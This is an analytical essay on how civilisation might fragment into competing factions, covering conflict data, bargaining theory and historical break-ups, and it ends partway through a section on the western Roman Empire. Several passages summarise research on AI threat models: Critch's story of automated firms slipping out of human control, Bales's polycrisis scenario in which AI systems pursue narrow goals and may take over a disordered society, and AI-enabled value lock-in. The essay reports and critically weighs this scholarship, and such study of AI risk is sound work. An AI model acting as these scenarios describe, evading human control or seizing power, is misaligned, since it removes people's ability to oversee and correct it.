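# The risk that civilisation fragments into competing factions, and ways to prevent it

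## What fragmentation means and how to measure it

Fragmentation is the division of one political order into several centres of power that no longer accept a common authority or a common way to settle disputes. The order may be a state, as when a civil war leaves a government in the capital, a breakaway province with its own army and several militias that each run a few districts. It may also be the looser order between states, which has no government and rests on treaties, shared organisations and the habit of negotiating. The groups that these divisions separate are called factions. A faction can be a state, party, militia, company or movement, as long as its members can act together and pursue their aims against other groups.

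An older word, "Balkanisation", describes part of the same idea. Journalists and politicians adopted it around the end of the First World War, after the Ottoman and Habsburg empires had broken into small and often hostile states, and opponents of secession still use it as an insult. "Fragmentation" is more neutral, which is useful because some people defend division. Rival centres of power can restrain a tyrant, and several governments are less likely than one to make the same mistake at the same time. The fear is that division will go so far that nobody can stop a war, enforce a ban on a weapon or produce an account of events that all sides believe.

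### Where the boundaries lie

People use "fragmentation" to describe anything from a parliament whose members quarrel to a failed state. Three questions distinguish these cases. How many centres of power can make decisions and carry them out alone? Can those centres use force? Can any body settle disputes between them and normally get the losing side to comply?

| | Centres that can act alone | Who can use force | Who settles disputes |
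|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Several | Usually several of them | Nobody whom all sides accept |
| Polarisation | One government, with hostile camps under it | The state | Courts, elections, parliament |
| State collapse | Anything from none to many | Nobody reliably controls it | Nobody who can enforce a ruling |
| Peaceful decentralisation | Several, within agreed limits | The central state | A constitution and its courts |
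| Several great powers | Several | All of them | Treaties and diplomacy, when they work |

Polarisation is growing distance or hostility between groups that still live under the same institutions. Two parties that loathe each other still belong to one political order if they hand over office after losing an election. They stop belonging to it when the loser rejects the count or the court's ruling and has enough organised, and ultimately armed, support to defy the result successfully. Polarisation can lead to fragmentation, but a country can also stay polarised for decades without breaking up.

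A state collapses when its government loses the ability to enforce rules and control organised violence on its territory. The political scientists Daniel Lambach, Eva Johais and Markus Bayer add tax collection to that list, and using their definition they found 17 collapsed states between 1960 and 2007. Collapse and fragmentation often happen together, but either can happen without the other. The Afghan republic collapsed in 2021, but a single movement, the Taliban, took over almost the whole country. In Myanmar, the Wa have run their own territory with their own army since 1989, while a government in the capital went on governing much of the rest.

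Decentralisation is easier to distinguish from fragmentation. Scotland and Nunavut make some of their own laws, and courts can rule on disputes with London or Ottawa over who may decide what. Even a complete separation can happen without fragmentation. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the number of governments that could act alone rose from one to two, but the two continued to settle their business by agreement.

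Fragmentation is hardest to distinguish from a world of several great powers. States have never lived under a world government, so they have always been able to act alone, and most have always been able to fight. An extra great power does not by itself fragment the world. But the arrangements that governments use in place of a common authority can break down, including arms treaties, arbitration, the United Nations Security Council and trade rules. In this sense, a world of five powers that keep their treaties is less fragmented than a world of two that have stopped talking. Economists have tried to estimate the cost of one such breakdown, the division of world trade into rival blocs.

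### The effective number of factions

The simplest measure of division is a count of factions, and it is a poor one, because a militia of forty men and an army of forty thousand each add one to the total. Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera dealt with the same difficulty for political parties in *"Effective" Number of Parties* (1979). Their formula carries over directly. Write each faction's share of power as a fraction, square the shares, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

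N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

If power is counted in soldiers, the sum of squares is the chance that two soldiers picked at random serve the same faction, where the same soldier can be picked twice. N is the number of equal factions that would give the same chance.

If three factions have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, and one divided by 0.38 gives an N of about 2.6. Ten factions with 10 per cent each give ten squares of 0.01, a sum of 0.1 and an N of exactly 10. If one of the ten instead has 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the large faction's square is 0.8281 and the small ones add 0.0009 in total. N is then about 1.2, even though there are still ten factions, because one of them dominates.

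N depends mostly on the large factions. If the nine small groups in the last example merged into one 9 per cent bloc, N would move from 1.21 to 1.20. If the 50 per cent faction in the first example split into two equal halves, N would rise from 2.6 to 3.9. N therefore changes a lot when an army or a ruling party breaks in two and hardly at all when small militias multiply, which is about right if the question is who governs.

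The most important thing N leaves out, however, is hostility. Two equal factions give an N of 2 whether they are parties that alternate in office or armies that shell each other's cities. N also doesn't account for alliances. Ten equal factions in two firm alliances behave more like two factions than ten, so whoever calculates N must first decide whether to count factions or alliances.

N can also change a lot depending on what the analyst counts as power. Suppose a government and two rebel movements have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the fighters in a country, but 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the public revenue. Measured in fighters, N is 2.6. Measured in revenue, it is 1.5, and the same country looks close to unified. Both figures are valid, but fighters matter more for whether the rebels can hold a town next month, and revenue matters more for whether the government can outlast them or buy them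 back. A single N is therefore of little use to readers unless the analyst says what the shares measure.

The last weakness is that N doesn't capture the danger from small groups that can do damage out of proportion to their size. A faction with 1 per cent of a country's soldiers barely changes N, even if it has a weapon that can kill millions. Much of the argument about artificial intelligence and fragmentation is about this gap between a group's share of power and what it can do, and three terms come up often. A language model is a program that produces text or computer code by predicting one small piece after another. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, typically billions of numbers that developers adjust by training the program on enormous amounts of text. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line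 to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, whereas a company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account.

### What conflict counts can tell

Nobody publishes an effective number of factions for the world, or for most countries, because there is almost no reliable data on each faction's share of power. Analysts use indicators instead, and these differ by level. Between states, the useful indicator is the number of conflicts in which governments fight each other. Inside a state, the useful indicators are the number of separate conflicts, the number of armed groups outside the state's control, and how much territory those groups hold or dispute. Within a society that still has one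 government, surveys of trust are the closest measure of fragmentation.

The most widely used conflict data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. It recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year since its data begin in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Thirteen of these were wars, which UCDP defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. That was the most wars since 1992. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023.

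Counts of armed conflict measure fighting, so they can miss fragmentation. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines a state-based conflict as fighting over government or territory between two organised parties, at least one of them a government, that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. The threshold applies to each pair of opponents. If fighting between a government and one rebel group kills 25 people in a year, UCDP records a conflict. If the group then splits in two and the government's fighting with each half kills 20 people, the conflict drops out of the data, although the country now has more factions and more deaths.

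A second rule hides splintering on a larger scale, because UCDP allows a state only one civil conflict over control of its government in any year, however many groups take part. The Week's *Armed groups on the rise* reports that Syria had more than 1,000 armed groups in 2014, and that the Libyan city of Misrata alone had 236 registered at the end of the 2011 war. Under UCDP's rules, all the Syrian groups that wanted to replace the government counted as one conflict. But UCDP codes a struggle over territory as a separate conflict for each state involved, so the Kurdish question appears several times. UCDP's companion dataset, which lists each pair of opponents separately, is better for studying fragmentation.

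The number of conflicts per country is more informative than the world total. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, a yearly overview of the UCDP data from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), found that the 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, only 16 of which had a single conflict. Myanmar and Israel each had five, but all of Myanmar's were civil conflicts, while three of Israel's were with other states. Several movements are pulling Myanmar apart, whereas Israel has many enemies but firmly controls its own army. Rustad sees the rising number of conflicts per country as a sign of growing complexity, with more actors involved, which seems fair. A year earlier, in a press statement for PRIO's *Conflict Trends* (2025), she had gone further and called the world "far more violent, and far more fragmented" than a decade before. The conflict counts support the claim about violence but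 are only indirect evidence of fragmentation.

The case for fragmentation between states is stronger. Governments that go to war have, for the moment, given up on other ways of settling their dispute, and the number of such conflicts rose from two to eight in two years. That is a large increase, but the numbers are very small and the conflicts are not independent, because PRIO connects several of them to one regional confrontation involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States.

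Deaths are even more concentrated. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 per cent of all battle deaths in 2025, according to Uppsala University. Given that share, the formula for N limits the effective number of conflicts, weighted by deaths, to at most 2.6, however the remaining deaths are divided among the other 64 conflicts.

UCDP's separate count of non-state conflicts is evidence, though not very strong, against the more dramatic accounts of fragmentation. In these conflicts, two organised armed groups, neither of them a government, fight each other and at least 25 people die in a year. The number should rise if the world is dissolving into armed factions, but it fell from 79 in 2024 to 75 in 2025, and Uppsala University puts the deaths at around 14,500, the lowest since 2013. Many of these conflicts are small and flare up only now and then, as Rustad notes, so a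 change of four means little. Deaths can also fall without armed groups becoming any less independent of the state, for example when two drug cartels agree on a border.

None of these figures is as exact as it looks. PRIO originally reported 61 state-based conflicts for 2024, but its 2026 summary describes 65 as six more than in any earlier year, which would put 2024 at no more than 59. Either the older counts have since been revised down or one of the statements is wrong. The figures for deaths are even less exact. PRIO, using UCDP's data, gives a total of 245,000 for 2025, well above the year before, while the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI has conflict deaths falling over the same year, from 249,000 to 238,000. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which classifies conflicts under the laws of war and sets no fixed number of deaths, counts roughly twice as many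 conflicts as PRIO. ICRC's *Philippines* (2026) mentions about 130 in 2025, more than double the number in 2009. The long upward trend appears in both UCDP's series and the ICRC's, so it deserves much more weight than a change from one year to the next.

### Armed groups and the territory they hold

The Red Cross also surveys its delegations every year about the armed groups they deal with, which comes closer to measuring fragmentation itself. The survey covers any non-state group that can cause violence of humanitarian concern, including criminal gangs as well as rebels. ICRC's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025) reported 383 such groups in more than 60 countries. About 74 million people lived under their full control and another 130 million in areas where control was disputed, which together is about one person in forty worldwide.

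*Engaging armed groups at the International Committee of the Red Cross* defines "full control" as a group's exclusive political and security control of a place, even if the central government still runs a school or clinic there. Bamber-Zryd (2025), in *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*, counted 92 groups with full control of some territory and 138 that contest territory. Of these groups, 185 had controlled or contested territory for at least four years. Across the whole survey, 328 groups provided security or public services or collected taxes, and 109 offered some kind of justice or dispute resolution.

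By the three-part test, this is fragmentation as well as conflict. A group that has taxed, policed and judged the people of a district for four years is a centre of power that can act alone and use force, and it has replaced the state's way of settling disputes with its own. It remains a centre of power even in a year without battles, when UCDP would record nothing.

Whether there is more of it than there used to be is harder to say.

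| Survey | Armed groups | People under full control or in contested areas | Of these, under full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 524 | 175 million | 64 million |
| 2024 | over 450 | 210 million | 83 million |
| 2025 | 383 | 204 million | 74 million |

The 2022 figures come from ICRC (2023), and the 2024 population figures come from Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025*. The number of groups has fallen by more than a quarter while the number of people affected has grown. Bamber-Zryd attributes the latest fall mainly to changes in method and ICRC's reduced capacity, along with some real mergers between groups, and warns that the survey reflects the delegations' daily work and is not an academic study. The number of groups is therefore almost useless for measuring a trend. ICRC's fundraisers nonetheless present the 383 groups as "an unprecedented fragmentation of violence"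 in *Humanitarian outlook 2026*, which is hard to reconcile with the 524 groups counted three years earlier.

The population figures are the better guide, though still rough, and they suggest an increase since 2022 that has levelled off. *Engaging armed groups at the International Committee of the Red Cross* calls such estimates notoriously difficult, and a front line that moves past one large city can shift the total by millions. Fewer groups with more people under them could also mean that some factions are consolidating. This may make little difference to the people who live there, but a government that wants to negotiate would much prefer three organised opponents to thirty.

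### Trust

A country still ruled by one government has no rebel districts to count, so the thing to measure is whether people are moving towards rejecting common institutions. The General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, asks Americans whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful". The share who said most people can be trusted fell from about 46 per cent in 1972 to about 34 per cent in 2018. Later rounds are hard to compare because the pandemic pushed the survey from home interviews towards online questionnaires, but the Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question in 2023 and 2024 and also got 34 per cent.

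That decline is real, but it happened in one country, the United States, which remained a single political order throughout. It also concerns trust in strangers generally. A society can have little of that trust without having factions, and members of a tight faction may trust one another completely. Questions about specific groups are more relevant. Since the 1970s the American National Election Studies, another long-running survey, has asked voters to rate each party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and researchers use the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one to track hostility. This gap still measures polarisation rather than fragmentation. To measure fragmentation, researchers would have to ask people whether they would obey a court ruling or an election result that went against their side and, since they may not act as they said they would,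 observe what they do when that happens.

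## How division among many factions could end in catastrophe

Factions that reject any common court can still trade, observe a truce and leave each other alone for decades. Their division becomes catastrophic when something goes wrong that a common authority would have stopped or repaired. Researchers have described four such failures: bargains that collapse into war, a growing number of groups that can each cause a disaster, competition that no participant can stop, and damage that builds up faster than a divided society can repair it.

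In this literature, "catastrophe" can mean a war that kills a tenth of humanity or a loss that humanity can never undo, which are very different outcomes. Nearly all the evidence concerns disasters from which people could recover, and there is much less evidence for the arguments that a split could become permanent.

### Bargains that fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree in advance on whatever settlement the fighting would produce and keep the soldiers and money they would have lost. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that a theory of war has to explain this waste, and complained that most theories don't. The usual explanation is anarchy, the lack of a world government to punish attackers, but this only explains why states can fight, not why they would choose a destructive fight over a deal that avoids the losses.

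There is normally a deal that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose sides A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B on average, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war would.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a settlement in that range. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and will to fight, and a reason to exaggerate both. Before the war of 1904, most Russian leaders underestimated Japan's army. The Japanese could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

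The other reason is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but one would later have a reason to break it, and nobody could force it to comply. Fearon also considered prizes that rivals cannot divide, such as a throne, but thought them less important because side payments are usually possible. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are commitment problems too, because two claimants could draw lots for the throne if each could rely on the other to accept the result.

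Fearon's model of the commitment problem has infinitely many periods, but two are enough to show how it works. A and B dispute a good worth 1 in each period. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war in the first period keeps the good for both periods. A would win a war in the first period with a probability of 0.9, but B is growing stronger, and A's chance falls to 0.3 by the second.

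If A fights now, it has a 0.9 chance of winning a prize worth 2 and loses 0.1 in the fighting, so war is worth 1.7 to A. If A keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 in the first period, when B hands over the whole good. In the second period B can threaten a war that would be worth 0.6 to B (0.7 minus the 0.1 lost in fighting), so B will accept no less than 0.6 and A gets at most 0.4. The best credible peace therefore gives A only 1.4, so A attacks.

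War leaves B with only 0.1. If B could bind itself to give A the whole good now and 0.8 of it later, A would get 1.8 and B would get 0.2, and both would prefer that to fighting. But A knows in advance that B could break the deal in the second period and take 0.6 instead of 0.2.

The result depends on how large the shift in power is compared with the losses from war. If A's chance fell only to 0.6, peace could be worth 1.7 to A, so A would have nothing to gain by attacking. If each side's losses from war were at least 0.25, peace could hold even if A's chance fell to 0.3. If a court or an overlord could make B keep its promise, the size of the shift would not matter. The loss of a common authority is therefore dangerous even among factions that understand each other perfectly.

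In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion later. He thought this motive was common in practice, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A would win with a probability of 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.4 if B did, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. A will accept no less than 0.6 of the good, because it could get that by attacking. B will accept no less than 0.5 for the same reason. These shares add up to more than the whole, so no division satisfies both sides, although both would prefer many divisions to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise. Fearon doubted that this problem alone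 had caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that expected its rival to get there first might think its own chance of winning a later war would soon fall to almost nothing. In the two-period example, a fall to zero cuts the value of peace for A to 1.1. However, leaders would have to believe in the shift and see it coming, and they could be badly overconfident about both.

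More factions mean more places where a bargain can fail. Among n factions there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two factions have one relationship to manage, ten have 45 and two hundred have 19,900. The number of pairs overstates the danger, because distant factions mostly have nothing to fight about and alliances settle many disputes at once. But it also omits the way relationships affect each other. When one faction changes sides, the balance of power shifts for several others, and each shift can create a new commitment problem.

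Civil wars provide the best evidence. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, David Cunningham (2006) argued that wars last longer when they have several "veto players", groups whose approval a settlement needs. Fewer agreements suit everyone, each side knows less about the others, and groups change alliances or hold out for a better offer. His later work covers more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. In *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, Cunningham (2011) reports that a war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. He also reports in *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* that wars with several veto players kill more people, are more likely to involve genocide, and lead to shorter periods of peace.

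Some of this link could run the other way, since a long war gives armed groups time to split. Evidence from before the fighting starts helps address this problem. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2013) found that more divided self-determination movements were much more likely to end up in a civil war. Deep grievances could still cause both the division and the war.

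Having few parties does not guarantee safety either. David Cunningham compares Rwanda, where two combatants began negotiating early and signed an agreement, with Burundi, where talks lasted a decade. Rwanda's agreement was signed in August 1993, and the genocide began the following April.

### More groups able to cause a disaster

When factions armed with rifles fail to reach a bargain, they fight long wars. Such failures threaten civilisation only if some of the factions have far more destructive weapons, and the spread of those weapons is a danger even when nobody is bargaining.

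In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

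That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that there are always some, called the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

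Bostrom illustrates the idea with an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would discover the method and some would publish it. In his optimistic version, glass and batteries would be banned after the first cities were destroyed, and enforcing the bans would take informers, raids and constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down and societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Fragmentation here is both a result of the technology and a reason why nobody can control it.

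A simple formula shows how the number of factions affects this danger. If each of n factions has a probability p of causing a disaster in a year, and each acts independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that one faction causes no disaster is (1 − p), so the chance that none of the n factions causes one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 per cent, the results are as follows.

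| Factions able to cause a disaster | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 86% |

Nobody has measured p, so the table shows how risk grows with numbers and nothing about how high it is.

The formula also wrongly assumes that factions act independently, when in fact they react to the same wars and buy the same equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions rely on the same AI models, their failures may also become correlated. As long as each of two hundred factions has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, correlation can raise the yearly chance of at least one disaster only slightly, from 18 per cent to at most 20 per cent. If all two hundred acted on exactly the same trigger, the chance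 would fall to 0.1 per cent, but two hundred disasters would then happen at once.

A larger problem is that p probably changes with n. One attack can teach other factions how to carry out their own or provoke them to retaliate. New factions also differ from the old ones. If a nuclear state breaks in two and only one half keeps the weapons, the number of dangerous actors stays the same. A break-up that ends a bitter conflict could even make both halves less dangerous.

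Unity can raise p as well. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group of people. He argues that totalitarian rule creates many of its members, and names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whom the Cultural Revolution turns against humanity. A novel is thin evidence for a causal claim, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If repression cut the number of dangerous factions from two hundred to ten, p would have to rise from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent to cancel the gain. That twentyfold increase is large, but it is hard to rule out because the starting figure is a guess.

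If weapons were as easy to build as those in the thought experiment, the number of factions might matter little, because even a single unified country would contain millions of people who could build one. Fragmentation would then matter mainly because it weakens policing. The Red Cross counted 92 armed groups with full control of some territory in 2025, and a government's inspectors cannot enter those places without the group's consent. A ban on dangerous research is only as effective as its enforcement in the least cooperative place where someone can do that research.

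Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His general remedy, much stronger preventive policing and global governance, would bring its own dangers, including the kind of rule that Ćirković fears.

### Competition that no participant can stop

Factions that only want to keep up with their rivals can together cause a disaster that none of them wants, even if no one attacks.

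Suppose a faction gains 3 by dropping a safety check, and each dropped check causes 10 worth of damage that falls equally on everyone. A single authority would bear the whole 10, so it would keep the check. Three equal factions would also keep it, because each would bear 3.3 of the damage it caused, which is still more than 3. With four factions, each would bear only 2.5 of the damage it caused, so all four would drop the check. Each would then gain 3 and suffer 10, and any one of them that restored its check would lose another 0.5.

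Two factions can be enough, rather than four, when each cares about its position relative to the other. A government that fears its rival more than the damage will drop the check anyway.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave a well-known account of where this could lead in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many actors produce together, although none of them intends it and none can prevent it alone. In Critch's main story, companies gradually hand their management over to AI systems, because automated firms decide faster and undercut the rest. These firms increasingly trade with one another, and people lose track of what they are doing. Production keeps growing until it uses up things that people need to live and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch argues that making each company's AI safer would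 not be enough to stop this process, because if the owners of one firm pulled it back, another would take its place.

Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) sets out a more cautious version. In it, groups that delegate decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until the most powerful groups have handed over most of their control. The systems then pursue the narrow interests of whoever deployed them, and may waste resources on fights in which everyone loses. They may also work best with targets that are easy to measure. For example, a system that maximises national income might choose a highly polluting industrial policy that makes people worse off.

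Critch's story requires people to remain unable to stop something that is visibly killing them. Owners, voters and armies would all have reasons to step in long before the oxygen ran out, and AI systems that did what their owners wanted would help them. Bales gives three reasons why they might still fail: the elites who could act may be benefiting from the arrangement, any group that withdraws alone falls behind, and people may struggle to identify the cause or agree on a remedy. These reasons explain a long delay well, but they explain a permanent failure less well, because the elites would also die without oxygen.

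Governments have also stopped harmful competition without a common ruler. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, almost every country gave up the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That case was unusually easy, since relatively few companies made the chemicals and those companies could develop substitutes. An AI treaty, by contrast, might restrict the technology that each side believes will decide the next war. The argument is therefore strongest for military and economic rivals that cannot check each other's compliance, and much weaker for companies that operate under one government.

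### Damage that accumulates

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects, could also come without any single decisive failure. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many less severe disruptions could weaken society over a long time, until some shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Most writers on AI have instead imagined a sudden catastrophe, usually the takeover of the world by a superintelligent system.

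Her illustration is set in 2035. Faked recordings have made it nearly impossible to tell real events from invented ones. Criminals break into networked household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, governments watch their citizens constantly, and complex financial products have made markets fragile. Then AI-driven cyberattacks hit power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets, riots follow, and people who already distrust every official source resist efforts to restore order. Governments busy with crises at home cannot organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

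The attack on the grids would be terrible in any world, but a world that could still coordinate would repair them. Division causes harm late in this sequence, by preventing that repair.

Bales calls the more general mechanism a "polycrisis", in which AI causes several separate harms that make each other worse and together are large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality can create a group of ambitious people who see no place for themselves in the existing order and try to overthrow it. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many of the effects, so they have less reason to fix them. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is happening.

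Bales considers three ways fragmentation could end in catastrophe. A society that can no longer act together cannot stop a small group from using AI to seize control, so a period of many weak factions might end in extreme concentration of power. Competition could also lead to a loss of control. Finally, AI systems could take over, which would be easier in a society already in disarray.

Neither author estimates how likely any of this is. Bales claims only that the danger is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately concentrates on the cases where things go wrong. He accepts, for instance, that AI might help cyber defenders more than attackers, and that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. Because his argument sets such possibilities aside, it can show that catastrophe is possible but not that it is likely.

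The claim that recovery would fail is the hardest part of the argument to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. This supports her view of how harm spreads, but it gives little reason to think the harm would be irreversible, because most economies were growing again within about a year of the first lockdowns.

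Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for a different reason, which is that they leave people out. As he reads them, every feedback makes the danger worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over its use. Different political systems will also adopt AI at different speeds, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

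This criticism of the scenarios is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh mentions feedback that limits an escalating process and asks how one could detect the point where it stops working, but her 2035 story doesn't include any such feedback. The historical cases are also better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička himself notes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

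Jedlička's critique is reassuring, but it also points to a new way society could fragment. He expects that some people will come to depend on the AI industry for their living while others lose work and status to it, and that the two groups could become hostile camps. Resistance might therefore keep people from slowly becoming helpless but split the country in the process. He says little about recovery. He writes that societies have often corrected themselves in time, but the ones that survived to draw this lesson are a biased sample.

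### What would make a split permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from two outcomes that people could survive: a collapse from which civilisation can never be restored to a viable state, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They insist that each step towards these outcomes needs its own evidence, so proving that AI could cause a severe disaster would not prove that the survivors could never rebuild.

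By that standard, even a very long civil war is recoverable. An event that kills 15 per cent of humanity, just enough to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, is also recoverable in principle. The easy nuclear weapons he imagines are a partial exception. People would remember or rediscover how to make them, so a society that rebuilt far enough to produce glass and electricity would face the same danger again. Recovery would still be possible, but each recovery might be short.

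Divisions between hostile groups have usually ended because rulers died, children doubted what their parents believed, traders and books crossed the border, or one side conquered the other. A split could be permanent only if something blocked all of these.

AI might make divisions last by preserving each group's beliefs. A government or a sect could train models on its own doctrine and use them to teach children, answer questions and watch for dissent. Human officials age, change their minds and die, whereas a computer can copy a model exactly and run it indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically possible to keep an institution's values fixed for an extremely long time. They focused mainly on a dominant institution, but several rival ones could try the same.

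There are early signs that models differ by origin. Jedlička cites tests in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions in line with the country's content rules, and mentions that Elon Musk's company xAI has marketed its Grok model as "anti-woke". He suggests that early choices like these could leave lasting traces in later models. But companies retrain and replace their models so often that the differences seen so far don't show that such traces last. They also don't show whether AI pushes groups towards separate beliefs, which other evidence addresses.

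Rivalry also makes it harder to freeze a belief. A faction that can't revise its ideas will make mistakes that its neighbours can exploit, so several locked-in factions should be less stable than one locked-in world government. However, a regime can hold its central doctrine fixed while it updates its weapons and factories, and if defence is much easier than attack, even a badly run faction may last. A lasting split would still require every faction to keep near-perfect control over its members' beliefs and to stay safe from the other factions the whole time, and neither is certain.

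Distance is another possible cause. In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that people who settled in space would diverge into groups, and eventually species, with different bodies, minds and values. No central government could control them, because nothing travels faster than light. A radio message takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Torres expected that settlements unable to understand or trust each other would have reasons to strike first, and wanted humanity to delay colonising space for as long as possible.

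The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020), though he focused more on the solar system. He pointed out that a technology for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. He expected distant colonies to become independent, and worlds to become rivals armed with more destructive weapons than any state has now.

The commitment problem gives these fears some support. A settlement that hears about its rival's strength years late cannot tell whether the balance of power has shifted, and nobody could enforce a treaty between them. But distance also makes attack slow and expensive, and a settlement with a whole planetary system to use would have little reason to fight over another. In a 2019 reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković called the prediction of war between colonies unpersuasive and warned that fear of it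 could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Advocates of settlement add that several independent worlds would protect humanity against a disaster that destroyed one of them.

Separation across space could well be permanent, since nobody could recall settlers who had left for another star. That alone would not be a loss, because two settlements that exchange a message every eight years would have hardly any disputes that needed a common authority. The danger is greater at short range, where colonies could quarrel over the same asteroids and reach each other with weapons. Even there, governments have time to agree on rules, because a colony on Mars would need spare parts and medicine from Earth for many years before it could break away and survive without them.

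## What past fragmentations did and how they ended

Most writing about catastrophic division is forecasting, and the best check on it is what happened when earlier political orders broke up. The western Roman Empire, the Latin Church, the Chinese republic and three communist federations each lost a common authority. One of these breakups killed nobody and others killed millions, though many of the death tolls are little better than guesses.

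### The western Roman Empire after 400

Taxes and the army they paid for held the western Roman Empire together. Emperors collected money and grain in the rich provinces around the Mediterranean and spent most of it on soldiers, many of whom guarded the poorer northern frontier. The coinage, roads and law that came with this system also let merchants sell ordinary goods hundreds of kilometres away.

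At the end of 406, groups of Vandals, Alans and Suebi crossed the Rhine, and over the next few years Roman generals often fought each other for the throne instead of driving the invaders out. Each province the emperor lost cut his revenue, which left him with fewer soldiers to defend the rest. The worst loss came in 439, when the Vandals captured Carthage and with it the taxes and grain of North Africa. About five years later the emperor Valentinian III admitted in a law that he could no longer raise enough to feed and clothe his troops. In 476 a general named Odoacer deposed the emperor in Italy and did not appoint another.

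By about 500, six sizeable kingdoms had replaced the empire in the West: those of the Vandals, Visigoths, Ostrogoths, Franks, Burgundians and Suebi. Britain had broken into an unknown number of smaller territories.

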